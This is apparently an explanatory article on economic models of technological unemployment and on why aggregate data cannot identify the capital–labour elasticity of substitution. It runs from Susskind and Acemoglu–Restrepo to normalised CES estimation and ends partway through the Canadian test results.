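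The railway took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses kept growing, because more goods and passengers needed carrying to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could have said that sixty years of steam power had only made horses more useful. Their numbers still fell once an engine could do their work in the field and on the road. Optimists who rely on the historical record face the same difficulty, since past growth in demand for human labour does not rule out a later machine that replaces it.

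Lower pay could not have kept horses in work either, because a horse's work had to be worth at least the cost of its feed, stabling and care. Once a tractor could do the work for less, farmers stopped breeding replacements. The same reasoning applies in Samuelson's robot example, with the horse's upkeep as the subsistence wage.

Critics of the comparison with horses reply that people can learn new kinds of work. Their main argument, that new tasks keep appearing in which people have the advantage, belongs to the third view of technological unemployment. They add that people sometimes prefer to deal with other people, so a market for human waiters, nurses or musicians could survive machines that do the job equally well. People, unlike horses, can also own shares, vote and change the law.

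The last reply is about income and does not answer Leontief's claim about work. If a country taxed its machines and paid everybody a pension, people would live better than the horses did, but employers would not need their labour any more than before. D'Orlando accepts that the economy reabsorbed workers displaced by machines in the past, but expects robots that can produce without human help to cause long-term mass unemployment. The unemployed would live on a subsidy whose level politicians would set.

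### Susskind's model of shrinking work

The comparison with horses does not explain why people would run out of things to do. The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind offers an explanation in *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017). He accepts much of the optimists' case, and agrees with David Autor that machines raise the value of the tasks they cannot do. He and Autor disagree about whether people will keep doing those tasks.

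Economists had generally assumed that machines could take over only routine tasks, those whose rules people can spell out. In 2003 Autor and two colleagues gave driving as an example of a task that machines could not take over, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app could do it by the end of the year. Susskind argues that a machine does not have to follow the rules a person follows, so it can do a task even if people cannot state those rules.

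In the model, making any product takes two tasks. *Traditional capital*, such as a delivery van, always does the first. Either a worker or *advanced capital*, such as software that drives the van, can do the second. Products range from simple to complex, and the more complex the product, the greater the worker's advantage over advanced capital. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, so advanced capital does the second task for all products below a certain level of complexity, and workers do it for the rest.

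Consumers spend the same amount on every product, and a fixed fraction of that money, written ψ (psi), pays for the second task. If machines do the second task for a fraction q of the products, then

labour share = ψ × (1 − q).

When ψ is one half, workers receive 40 per cent of all income if q is 0.2 and 20 per cent if q is 0.6.

Better traditional capital, such as a faster van, does not change the cut-off q. It makes driving more valuable for every product, whether a worker or software drives, and wages rise in step with other incomes. This is the effect optimists have in mind. Better advanced capital moves q towards the complex end. Driving is still more valuable with the vans, but software now does it for more products, and workers must crowd into the rest. So far Susskind has shown only that workers' incomes fall relative to those of capital owners, and their pay could still rise.

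The second version of the model adds saving over time. Advanced capital becomes more productive at a steady rate, and households respond to the returns by accumulating more of it. Both changes raise the cut-off, q, so machines take over more tasks. The economy settles only when q reaches 1 and people have no tasks left. As q rises to 1, the wage falls towards zero and capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent. The owners of traditional capital do especially well, because the model keeps their stock fixed while everything used alongside it grows.

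The absolute wage falls because of the condition at the cut-off, where a worker and a machine cost the firm the same for the same work. The wage there equals the number of machines needed to replace one worker, multiplied by the rent on each machine. If it takes four machines at £5,000 a year each, the worker earns £20,000. If the machines improve until two are enough, the worker earns £10,000, unless the rent has risen. In Susskind's model the rent settles at a constant level while the machines keep improving. In the simulation, where they improve by 5 per cent a year, the wage would eventually halve about every 14 years. The simulation does not work for every choice of numbers, but the final state follows from the equations.

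The result depends on assuming that machines keep getting better at every task people do, while people get no better at any of them and no new tasks appear. If workers became more productive as fast as machines did, the number of machines needed to replace a worker would stop falling, and the wage would not go to zero. Susskind's examples of tasks that machines unexpectedly mastered show that machines have improved at some tasks, but not that they will eventually master all of them or that no new tasks will appear.

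### Complete automation without collapsing wages

Küsters and Schneider trace the idea of an economy that needs no workers to Aristotle, who wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would need neither servants nor slaves. Recent models start from such an economy or end in one, and they disagree about whether wages collapse. The product of machines per worker and rent per machine at Susskind's cut-off explains most of the disagreement.

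Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, starts with a robot that does exactly one person's work and never improves. Owners can convert ordinary machines into robots and back, and they do so until both earn the same return. When the robots arrive, the wage drops at once because each worker, human or robotic, has less ordinary machinery to use. As the economy grows, owners add robots and ordinary machines in the same proportion, so the rent on a robot stays constant and the wage never recovers. Workers' share of income therefore shrinks towards zero.

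Hoon contrasts this with a second kind of robot, which helps people and cannot work alone, such as a device that lets an older worker lift heavy loads. Wages may fall when these robots arrive, but afterwards wages grow without limit. Other results in the same project are less bleak even for the first kind of robot. Buildings take time to construct and make both people and robots more productive, so investment in them raises wages.

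In a third model people themselves teach the machines. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that doing a task produces data about it, whoever does it, and that the data make machines better at the task. Workers therefore help to train their own replacements. Whether machines end up doing everything depends on how easily the economy can swap one task for another. (This is an elasticity between tasks, and differs from the σ that measures swaps between capital and labour.)

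If tasks cannot easily replace one another, as in a hospital that needs both surgery and nursing, the economy must keep producing the tasks that machines do poorly. This generates data about those tasks, and the machines improve until they eventually take over everything. If tasks are easy to swap, production concentrates on what machines already do well. Data accumulate there, the other tasks stay with people, and wages grow without limit. Automation becomes complete when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1/η, where η (eta) measures how strongly extra data improve a machine. If η is one half, for example, the threshold is 2.

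Farboodi and her co-authors point out that this is odd, because with the machines' abilities held constant, workers do better when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, since their own tasks become bottlenecks. Once data accumulate, however, the data from those bottleneck tasks train the machines. If data from one task also help with others, and a chain of such links connects all the tasks, complete automation follows however easy or hard the tasks are to substitute.

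Yet in the fully automated case, wages rise at first and then level off rather than collapse. It takes ever fewer machines to replace a worker, as in Susskind's model, but each unit of capital earns more as machines improve across the whole economy, and the two effects cancel out. Susskind's machines depend on a stock of traditional capital that neither grows nor improves, so their earnings do not rise enough to offset the fall in the number needed to replace a worker. If capital can accumulate in the data model, output grows explosively but wages still stagnate.

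The model also implies that, if the stock of capital is constant, the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, following a power law. For example, it might halve between the tenth year and the twentieth, then take until the fortieth to halve again. People keep these tasks, even ones a machine could do, because machines are more valuable elsewhere. The model assumes full employment, so it can describe low pay but not unemployment.

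In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's (2024) model, the outcome depends on how complex human work can get. They rank tasks by the computing power needed to perform them and assume that machines can perform steadily more complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit and enough of the work is highly complex, people always have enough to do and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investors build the capital to employ them. Whether a collapse is possible therefore depends on the distribution of complexity in human work and the limit of what machines can do, neither of which anyone has measured.

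Pascual Restrepo, writing in 2025, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and asks what people would then earn. As computing power grows, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though it may leave some inessential ones to people. A person's wage converges to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. That value is again the number of machines that replace a worker multiplied by what each earns, and it need not be zero. But total output grows with computing power and no longer depends on the number of workers, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

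## The view that the outcome depends on a race between automation and new tasks

On the third view of technological unemployment, new tasks appear as machines take over old ones. In Susskind's account, by contrast, the list of tasks is fixed, and machines take them over until people have none left. Late in the nineteenth century, railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dock workers, but the same changes created work for machinists, railway conductors and managers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) modelled this process in *The Race between Man and Machine*. They also used the model to answer Leontief's comparison of people with horses, arguing that people have an advantage over machines in new and more complex tasks, an advantage that horses lacked.

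### A line of tasks with a moving threshold

The economy's tasks can be arranged in a line from simplest to most complex. A machine is equally productive at every task it can do, while people are more productive at more complex tasks. Either machines or people can do the tasks below a certain threshold, but only people can do those above it. Automation raises the threshold. Each new task is added at the top and replaces the lowest task, as the computerised office replaced nineteenth-century bookkeeping methods, so the number of tasks stays the same. Since machines usually do the lowest tasks, each new task takes one away from capital and gives one to labour.

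Firms automate a task only when a machine can do it for less than a worker. If workers are cheap enough, firms still use them for some tasks that machines could do. Technology that lets machines do even more tasks then has no effect, even on wages, until machines become cheaper or workers more expensive.

In the simplest case, the economy has 100 equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. When a task becomes one per cent cheaper, firms use one per cent more of it and so spend the same amount on it as before. Each task therefore always receives one per cent of total income, which is why the labour share in this case equals the fraction of tasks that people do. Dividing labour's income by the number of workers gives the wage:

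wage = labour share × output per worker.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over three of them. The labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.57, which on its own would cut the wage by 5 per cent. The wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 5.3 per cent (60/57 − 1).

### Machines that are only slightly better

Whether output grows that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace. In the simple case, with the economy's total capital and labour fixed, moving one task in 100 from people to machines raises output by about ln *c* per cent, where *c* is the cost of doing the task with a worker divided by the cost of doing it with a machine. If the machine costs half as much, *c* is 2 and ln *c* is 0.69, so automating three tasks in 100 raises output by about 2.1 per cent. The table applies the formula to machines of different costs.

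| Machine's cost as a percentage of the worker's | Change in output per worker (%) | Change in the wage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | +0.3 | −4.7 |
| 50 | +2.1 | −3.0 |
| 18 | +5.3 | 0 |
| 10 | +7.2 | +1.8 |

The average wage rises only if the machines do the work for less than about a fifth of what workers cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo have since called technologies that replace workers while saving little money "so-so" technologies. A self-checkout till can be one, since it replaces the cashier but leaves customers to do the scanning, often with an employee there to help. Workers in other trades have more to fear from a machine that saves little than from one that saves a lot, because large savings make output so much cheaper that demand rises for the tasks people still do.

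Two forces determine the wage in each row. The *displacement effect* is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, and in the example it lowers the wage by 5 per cent whatever the machines cost. The *productivity effect* is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining 57 tasks because output is cheaper and larger. So-so automation has the full displacement effect but very little productivity effect.

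The table holds the stock of capital fixed, which is reasonable only for a few years. Automation raises the return on capital, so investors add machines and buildings until the return falls back to its normal level. The number of workers cannot grow in the same way, so in the long run the whole productivity gain goes to them. Machines that cost half as much as workers would cut the wage by 3 per cent at first but eventually leave it about 3.5 per cent above its starting level. If the machines saved almost nothing, the wage would fall by 5 per cent and then return roughly to its starting level. How long wages stay low depends on how quickly people save and invest.

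Unlike in Susskind's model, automation in this model always raises the wage in the long run as long as some tasks remain for people, even though it lowers the labour share.

In the model, automation also lowers employment, even in the long run. Households own capital as well as supplying labour, so their incomes rise faster than wages and they choose to work less. They do not count as unemployed under the International Labour Organization's definition. Acemoglu and Restrepo note, however, that the same equations would fit a labour market in which people cannot work as much as they like at the going wage. The model therefore predicts fewer jobs but does not establish whether the people without jobs want them.

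### New tasks at the top of the line

In the economy where people do 57 tasks, if three new tasks appear at the top, three of the machines' tasks drop out at the bottom. People again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and the labour share returns to 60 per cent. The wage is now above its original level by the full rise in output per worker. Economists use the term *reinstatement effect* for the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the model, new tasks always raise the wage, both immediately and in the long run.

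If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, people keep doing the same fraction of tasks. The labour share then stays constant and wages keep pace with output, even though machines take over more work every year. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this roughly describes the last two centuries of growth in Britain and the United States. They interpret the recent fall in the American labour share as a sign that automation has outpaced new tasks.

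The reinstatement effect assumes that machines cannot do a new task when it first appears, and that people are productive enough at it to make it worth adopting. If a worker costs twice as much as a machine, a firm will adopt the new task only if a worker can do more than twice as much of it as the machine did of the old task. Otherwise it is cheaper to leave the machine doing the old task.

If people were no more productive at new tasks than at old ones, firms would ignore new tasks whenever machines were cheaper than workers. If machines could do each new task as soon as it appeared, the threshold would be at the top of the line. Innovation would continue, but workers would have no tasks and the labour share would be zero.

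Acemoglu and Restrepo use census data to support the link between new work and human skill, showing that occupations with more new job titles employ people with more schooling. This suggests that educated workers have an advantage over less educated ones in new tasks. It does not show how long people as a whole will keep an advantage over machines, and Susskind doubts that this advantage will last.

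### Why cheaper labour should draw out new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo propose a mechanism that would keep automation and the creation of new tasks advancing at roughly the same speed. In the full version of their model, a fixed number of scientists can work either on automating tasks or on creating new ones, and they choose whichever is more profitable.

The profit from automating the next task depends on how much more it costs to have a person do it than a machine. When automation outpaces the invention of new tasks, the next task in line is one that people do comparatively well. Wages have risen by less than people's productivity at that task, so a person now costs less relative to a machine. Automating the task would save less money, and some scientists move to inventing new tasks. The automation threshold then advances more slowly, new tasks are added faster, and the labour share recovers.

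This correction is weakened because people do the new tasks too, so the higher long-run wage makes those tasks more expensive and less profitable to invent. The labour share recovers only if the profit from automation falls by more than the profit from new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this happens when automation is easy enough to invent relative to new tasks. When automation is somewhat harder to invent, the economy can settle at any of several labour shares and may not return to the one it left.

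Even when the mechanism works, it does not always restore workers' old position. After a lucky run of inventions in automation, the labour share and employment return to their earlier levels. But if automation has become permanently easier to invent, both end up lower. Productivity growth may also slow during the transition, because research has moved away from new tasks. If capital becomes cheap enough relative to labour, new tasks stop being profitable and machines end up doing everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare this outcome to what happened to Leontief's horses.

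In *The race between machines and humans*, an earlier summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) argued that pessimists such as Keynes and Leontief were wrong because new tasks had kept up with automation. They did not claim to know whether the current wave of automation was a temporary burst or a lasting change in how easily researchers can automate work, and they said economists still needed evidence on whether rapid automation prompts the creation of new tasks. Without that evidence, the theory explains how the past balance could have arisen but gives only weak grounds for expecting it to continue.

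Firms may also automate more than is good for the economy. Suppose a worker earns £30,000 at one firm and could earn £20,000 elsewhere, perhaps because the first firm pays extra to keep its staff. A machine that does the job for £25,000 saves the firm £5,000 a year, but the worker loses £10,000, so the economy is £5,000 worse off. Such high wages encourage so-so automation because the firm counts the worker's premium as a saving.

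### Tasks that become bottlenecks

Workers might keep their value even if no new tasks appeared, as long as the economy could not do without the tasks they still performed. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. A restaurant with free and instant bookkeeping still needs cooks, and cannot serve more meals than they can prepare. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so when machines make a task much cheaper, firms use only a little more of it, and a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that remain scarce.

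Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks. If those tasks previously received a share *s* of all income, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(λ/(1 − λ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. The table shows how much total output would rise if machines did all of that work with infinite productivity, and if they did the same for cognitive work worth a third of all income.

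| λ | Rise in output, software (%) | Rise in output, cognitive work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 238 |

The perfectly automated tasks receive no income because their output is no longer scarce. All income goes to the remaining tasks, including those people do. If λ were 1 or more, no task would be essential, and infinite productivity in one task would make total output infinite.

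Computers provide some evidence that λ is low. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet computer owners' share of American private business income fell from a peak of 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. Computing power became so cheap that firms spent a smaller share of income on it while using far more.

The same logic implies a race even without new tasks. Capital's share of income falls as machines improve at tasks they already do and rises as they spread to further tasks. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that these two forces can balance. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that, from 1950 to 2023, American machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If firms had used the improving machines only on the tasks machines already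 did in 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42 per cent, and at least 87 per cent of the growth in overall productivity would have been lost.

These figures are fragile because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate what fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation proceeded at only half the speed they measured, the estimated gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also assume a fixed list of tasks. In their model, a new task would be one more weak link and could easily reduce output, so they treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Tilling the soil, for example, counts as the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor.

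Bottleneck tasks protect workers only while machines cannot do them. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which 5 per cent of tasks always need people. Their examples of work that people might still do decades from now include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Perfect automation of the other 95 per cent would multiply output by about 3.6 if λ is 0.3. After that, output would be proportional to labour, workers would receive all the income, and wages would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. The calculation treats labour as a single input, which assumes that a displaced bookkeeper could run a kindergarten class.

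In two other scenarios, machines either take over the last task on a definite date or come ever closer to doing so. When Jones and Tonetti simulate automation at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, output explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

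Economists and AI developers therefore have a central disagreement about how much bottlenecks will constrain growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the difference between their growth forecasts to it. The data-driven model of Farboodi and her co-authors suggests one way bottlenecks could disappear, since people's work at a bottleneck produces the data from which machines learn. High pay at a bottleneck also gives firms a stronger reason to automate it. Jones and Tonetti themselves assume that, on average, firms next automate the tasks on which labour costs the most.

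### Workers and the tasks they happen to do

On this view, machines can complement the person doing a task at one date and replace them at another. While a task is just above the automation threshold, each takeover of a task below it makes output cheaper and raises demand for the task, so machines complement the person doing it. When the threshold passes the task, a machine replaces that person, even though their abilities have not changed. Hand-loom weaving went through both stages in about a generation.

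An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can replace some of a worker's labour and raise the value of the rest, as a computer can for an accounting clerk. Asking whether AI will replace accountants therefore leaves out which of their tasks it can do and how much of the job would remain.

The reinstatement effect, too, restores work to labour as a whole, but the new work need not go to the people who lost the old. "Radiology technician" was a new job title in the 1990 American census, but a displaced typist could not take the job without training. Acemoglu and Restrepo extend their model to include skilled and less skilled workers, and assume that the skilled have the advantage in new tasks. Automation then takes work mainly from the less skilled, while new tasks go first to the skilled, so both widen inequality in the short run. Less skilled workers benefit later, as new tasks become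 standardised and easier to learn. If standardisation is slow, the gap may stay wide for a long time.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models of this kind compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after it has adjusted. In between, displaced workers may be unemployed for months, lack the skills that new jobs require, or find that wages do not adjust enough for employers to hire them. The labour share could return to 60 per cent even if some of the people who did the three lost tasks never worked again.

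## Why economy-wide figures alone cannot separate substitution from technical change

All three views of technological unemployment depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily firms can use machines in place of workers. Statistical offices publish long series on output, capital, employment, wages and profits, but economists cannot calculate σ from these figures alone, because the figures reflect both substitution and technical change.

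Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden proved in 1965 that economy-wide figures cannot separate substitution from technical change without further assumptions, and published a fuller version with M. Rodriguez in 1978. Under their theorem, a production function with any other σ could have produced exactly the same complete record of one economy's output, capital, labour, wages and returns to capital, given a suitable bias in technical change.

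Marc Nerlove's survey *CES and Related Production Functions* (1967) notes two exceptions. An economist could calculate σ from the record if technology never changed, or the bias of technical change if capital per worker never changed, but no industrial economy meets either condition.

Economists call this a problem of *identification*. A quantity in a model is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would settle its value. A party's support is identified, so a poll of 10,000 people gives a better estimate of it than a poll of 100. A longer record of economy-wide figures, however, does not narrow the range of possible values for σ.

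### Two explanations for the same figures

Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve. Suppose that the price of coffee and the quantity sold both rise. A higher price does not make buyers want more coffee, so the demand curve must have shifted. A line drawn through the points before and after the change would not show how buyers respond to price. Measuring that response requires an event that shifts supply but not demand, such as a frost in Brazil.

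σ measures how strongly the amount of capital firms use per worker responds to *w*/*r*, where *w* is the wage and *r* is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital. A rise in *w*/*r* leads firms to use more capital per worker, but new technology also changes how much they want at a given *w*/*r*. Economy-wide figures show only the combined effect.

The constant-elasticity production function, usually called CES, in which σ is the same for every mix of capital and labour, makes this exact. Let *B* be the productivity of labour and *A* the productivity of capital, so that labour-augmenting progress raises *B* and capital-augmenting progress raises *A*. A unit of effective labour then costs *w*/*B*, and a unit of effective capital costs *r*/*A*. When effective labour becomes one per cent dearer relative to effective capital, firms use σ per cent less of it relative to capital. Their spending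 on labour relative to capital therefore rises by 1 − σ per cent, which gives the condition

labour share / (1 − labour share) = [(*w*/*B*) / (*r*/*A*)]^(1−σ).

Anyone can look up the labour share, *w* and *r*, but nobody observes *A* or *B* directly.

Suppose that over 30 years a country's *w*/*r* doubles, its output per worker doubles, and its labour share falls from 65 to 60 per cent. The ratio of labour's income to capital's then falls from 1.86 to 1.5. With *w*/*r* doubled, capital per worker must have risen about 2.5-fold.

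If σ is 0.5, firms found it hard to replace workers as labour became more expensive, and the rise in *w*/*r* alone would have raised the labour share from 65 to 72 per cent. But the share fell to 60 per cent, so on this assumption technical change must have lowered it, with *B*/*A* rising by a factor of 3.07.

A colleague who believes that σ is 1.5 would say that firms readily replaced workers with machines, so the rise in *w*/*r* alone would have cut the labour share to 57 per cent. On this view, the share fell only to 60 per cent because *B*/*A* rose 1.30-fold, which made workers more productive relative to machines and therefore better value.

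Both explanations fit the figures exactly. Under both, overall productivity rose by about 42 per cent, which is the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not account for. They differ in how much of that increase came from *A* and how much from *B*, and in what would happen next. The table shows the labour share that each predicts if *w*/*r* doubles again while technology stays the same.

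| | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Past change in labour's productivity, *B* (%) | +117 | +57 |
| Past change in capital's productivity, *A* (%) | −29 | +21 |
| Labour share if capital becomes cheaper and *w*/*r* doubles again (%) | 68 | 51 |
| Wage gain from 1% more capital (%) | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The two economists would therefore disagree about whether a subsidy for machinery would raise or lower labour's share of income, although both would expect wages to rise.

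The figures also fit the simplest case of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, in which σ is 1, if machines took over five tasks in every 100. In that case, cheaper capital would leave the labour share at 60 per cent unless it also led firms to automate more tasks. National figures like these cannot show whether machines took over people's tasks, machines became cheaper, or workers became more productive.

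### Curves that touch at a single point

Economists draw a production function as a set of curves called *isoquants*, each joining all the combinations of capital and labour that produce the same output. The slope at any point is the amount of capital needed per unit of labour to make up for a small loss of labour. If employers pay each input its marginal product, the slope equals *w*/*r*. When σ is low, the curve bends sharply, because machines rapidly become less useful as workers grow scarce.

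An economy uses only one combination of capital and labour each year, so an economist can observe only one point on that year's isoquant and infer the slope there from wages and returns to capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, depends on the isoquant's curvature, and measuring that requires information about combinations that firms did not choose. Isoquants with different values of σ can pass through the observed point with the same slope and differ only farther away.

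Suppose an economy uses 100 units of labour and 100 of capital, and workers receive 60 per cent of income. The table shows how much capital the economy would need to produce the same output with fewer workers.

| Units of labour | Units of capital needed if σ is 0.5 | Units of capital needed if σ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 90 | 120 | 116 |
| 70 | 280 | 159 |
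| 50 | no amount is enough | 225 |

The two technologies are almost identical near the observed point, but they imply very different answers to the pessimists' question of whether the economy could manage with half its workers.

If the economy stayed on the same isoquant while *w*/*r* changed, successive years would trace out the curve, and economists could measure σ from its curvature. But technical change moves the isoquants every year, so each year's point lies on a different curve. Whatever curvature an economist assumes, some shift in technology will make the new curve pass through the new point with a slope that matches the new *w*/*r*.

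### Why more years do not help

Nerlove gives a simple proof for CES functions, which he credits to Kenneth Arrow. It starts from an equation that holds under constant returns when employers pay inputs their marginal products:

growth of output = capital share × (growth of capital + growth of *A*) + labour share × (growth of labour + growth of *B*).

This one equation has two unknowns, the growth of *A* and the growth of *B*, so it cannot determine both. With a labour share of 60 per cent, an economist can add one percentage point to the growth of *B*, take one and a half points off the growth of *A*, and fit the year's output equally well. The labour-share condition adds a second equation but also a third unknown, σ.

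A record of 30 annual changes supplies 60 equations, two for each year. The 61 unknowns are 30 changes in *A*, 30 changes in *B*, and σ. Each extra year adds two equations and two unknowns, so a longer record still leaves one unknown too many. An economist can choose almost any σ and then calculate the yearly changes in *A* and *B* that make it fit the data.

The choice of σ is slightly limited within the CES family. If the labour share changes, σ cannot be exactly 1, because *A* and *B* have no effect on the share when σ is 1. If the share never changes, σ could be 1 with any combination of *A* and *B* that matches observed output.

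A long record can be especially uninformative, because in many growth models the economy settles on a path along which the labour share is constant. As Grossman and Oberfield observe, changes in relative wages then exactly offset changes in relative productivity. If *w*/*r* and *B*/*A* both double, the term in square brackets in the labour-share condition does not change, so the labour share stays the same whatever σ is. Two centuries of roughly stable labour shares would therefore be compatible with machines that replace workers easily or hardly at all.

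### Assuming a pattern for technical change

Economists can estimate σ if they make restrictive assumptions about how technology changes. The strongest is that progress is neutral, so that *A* and *B* grow at the same rate and *B*/*A* stays constant. In the imaginary country, that assumption gives an estimate of 1.31, which would be much too high if the true value were 0.5 and somewhat too low if it were 1.5.

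A weaker restriction lets *A* and *B* grow at different rates but requires each rate to be constant. This reduces the unknown annual changes to two growth rates, and Nerlove shows that σ is then identified as long as factor shares and capital per worker both vary. The method treats technical change as a steady trend and estimates σ from the movements of wages and capital around it.

The choice of restriction made a large difference in early American studies. Irving Kravis assumed neutral progress and obtained a σ of 0.64 for 1900–57. Paul David and Theo van de Klundert allowed different constant rates for 1899–1960 and obtained a long-run σ of 0.32. Nerlove shows why assuming neutrality can push the estimate up. If progress is really labour-augmenting, σ is below 1 and wages are rising relative to the cost of capital, technical change raises capital per worker as wages rise. Under the neutrality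 assumption, the whole increase in capital per worker is attributed to firms' response to wages.

Charles Ferguson went further and estimated σ by assuming that progress was neutral, then used that σ to calculate how biased progress had been. Nerlove called this "clearly nonsense" in view of the theorem, since the calculation of bias relied on an estimate that assumed no bias. David and van de Klundert did something similar in the second half of their paper.

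For decades after a 1976 study by Ernst Berndt, many economists thought American data supported a σ of 1. Pol Antràs argued in 2004 that this result came from the assumption of neutral progress. If capital per worker rises for decades while income shares stay fairly stable, and *B*/*A* is assumed constant, only a σ of 1 fits.

Grossman and Oberfield object that using a time trend assumes the problem away, because an economist cannot check whether *B*/*A* followed a steady trend without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb all the long-run movement in wages and capital, so that the estimate of σ reflects only how firms react to temporary changes. Firms often need years to redesign a factory, so the long-run value could be higher. Studies that use a trend usually find σ below 1, but this result may come partly from the method.

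### The normalised system

A more ambitious attempt came from Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*. They assumed a pattern for technical change explicitly in order to get round the theorem, but they allowed the pattern to bend. In their formula, the logarithm of each input's productivity changes with time, *t*, according to

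γ(*t*^λ − 1)/λ.

Here λ sets the shape of the productivity path, whereas in Jones and Tonetti it is the elasticity between tasks. If λ is 1, productivity grows at the constant rate γ. Growth slows if λ is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. Labour and capital each have their own γ and λ, so four numbers describe the whole history of biased technical change, replacing 90 unknown annual changes for the United States from 1953 to 1998.

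They also estimated three equations together, for labour's share, capital's share and output. The same σ appears in all three, so a value that fits the shares but not output will fit poorly overall.

The last element is *normalisation*. Production functions with different values of σ are comparable only if they share a starting point, as the isoquants in the table do at 100 units of labour and 100 of capital. Klump and colleagues set that point at the period's average output, capital, labour and income shares. Without normalisation, some of the function's parameters depend on σ and the units of measurement, and have no clear economic meaning.

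The estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, was between 0.5 and 0.7. Labour's productivity grew at an almost constant rate, while the growth of capital's productivity faded. Theory predicts this pattern for an economy with stable income shares and a σ other than 1, since only labour-augmenting progress can then continue indefinitely.

In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) defended the method with a Monte Carlo study, a test on artificial data. They chose a true σ and true rates of technical change, generated histories of capital, labour and technology with random disturbances, and calculated the resulting output, wages and returns. They then checked whether each estimation method recovered the chosen values from the artificial figures. Estimating the equations jointly worked better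 than estimating any one of them alone, especially with normalisation, and they concluded that identification was feasible after all.

Such a test can show that a method works when technical change follows the assumed pattern, but not that technical change in a real economy follows it. In *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (2012), the same three economists found that estimates of σ can be substantially biased when the researcher specifies technical progress wrongly. *The Identification of Directed Technical Change Revisited* (2014) used further simulations and found similar errors in the estimated direction of technical change when the researcher chose the wrong type of production function.

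Luoma and Luoto (2011), in *A Critique of the System Estimation Approach of Normalized CES Production Functions*, found that estimates of σ can be biased even when the assumed pattern is right. National accounts define output as the sum of payments to labour and capital, so a chance disturbance to wages also changes measured output. The usual estimation method treats output as if wages could not influence it. Luoma and Luoto used the 2010 simulation design to generate 1,000 artificial histories of 50 observations for each set of values, and found that this mistake pushes estimates of σ towards 1. They proposed a method that avoids the bias, but it is also unreliable when σ is close to 1, because the figures then contain almost no information about the separate paths of *A* and *B*. They advised against using the system in that case.

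### The Canadian test

The strongest evidence against the normalised system as a solution to this problem comes from Canada. In *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?* (2018), Stewart and Li applied the system to the Canadian business sector from 1961 to 2012. They expected the data to suit it because Statistics Canada had compiled all the series on a consistent basis, whereas earlier researchers had to improvise parts of theirs. They first checked that their program reproduced Klump and colleagues' estimate of σ for the United States, 0.556.

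The method searches for the values of σ and the other unknowns that make the observed figures most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the *log-likelihood*, and a higher number means a better fit. For Canada, the search found four separate peaks in the log-likelihood. The table gives its value at each peak, along with the growth rates of labour's and capital's productivity in the middle of the period and the average growth of overall productivity.

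| σ | Log-likelihood | Growth of labour's productivity (% a year) | Growth of capital's productivity (% a year) | Growth of overall productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.919 | 326.4 | +3.3 | −3.4 | 0.9 |
| 1.033 | 328.7 | −5.3 | +10.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.179 | 328.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 0.9 |
| 2.215 | 329.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 | 1.0 |

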